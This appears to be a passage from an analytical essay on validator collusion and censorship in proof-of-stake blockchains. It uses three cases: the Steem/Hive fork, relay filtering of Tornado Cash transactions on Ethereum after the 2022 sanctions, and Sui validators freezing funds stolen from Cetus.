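Later that month, opponents launched Hive, a copy of the chain that kept most people's balances but left out Steemit's coins. In May, Steem's witnesses used a software change to take coins worth several million dollars from accounts they accused of working against the chain.

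Witnesses earned rewards, but both sides were mainly fighting over Steemit's coins and control of the chain. The split ended the contest by giving each side its own chain.

The Steem case supports part of pintail and colleagues' argument, because exchanges voted with their customers' coins. It also shows that a community can remove an opponent's stake within weeks. But Hive didn't recover the original chain, and it needed exchanges, including Binance, which had helped with the takeover, to list its new coin. A fork on Ethereum would be harder, since far more businesses and loans depend on its ledger.

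### Ethereum after the 2022 sanctions

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where coins come from. Most validators soon began using blocks that specialist builders assembled and sent through services called relays. Several relays, including the largest, refused blocks containing transactions from sanctioned addresses.

*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that participants who intended to comply with the sanctions made 46% of Ethereum's blocks, and that the affected transactions took 85% longer on average to enter the chain. That delay is close to what the 46% share implies, since a transaction left out of 46% of blocks waits an average of 1/0.54, or about 1.85, blocks instead of one.

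These blocks omitted users' transactions, but the validators who made them didn't have to reject anyone else's blocks. A validator that included a Tornado Cash transaction could still get its block accepted and earn its reward. To stop such transactions altogether, a majority would have had to refuse to build on any block that contained one. Asked whether Coinbase would censor in this way if regulators demanded it, chief executive Brian Armstrong said it would probably stop staking instead.

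Builders and relays filtered transactions to avoid legal trouble, not to gain a larger share of rewards, and a builder that leaves out a transaction gives up the fee. The filtering declined from its peak in late 2022 as validators connected to other relays, and the Treasury lifted the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025. The filtering may not have ended, however. In the 2026 discussion of pintail and colleagues' proposal, a critic wrote that only a minority of the major relays did not censor. The critic feared that if issuance fell, validators would depend more on MEV and find it harder to refuse the most profitable relay.

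### Sui's frozen coins

In May 2025, a thief took more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on the proof-of-stake chain Sui. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a little over a third can block it. Validators agreed to ignore transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze about $160 million. Within days, stakers voted for a software change that moved the frozen money out of the thief's control.

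Sui's validators gained no extra rewards from the freeze, and nobody excluded a validator. But there were just over a hundred validators, and they organized the freeze within hours. They had a reason that nearly everyone accepted, and the Sui Foundation could speak to all of them. A proposal to take other validators' income would have neither advantage, although a government order or a small group of large companies might.
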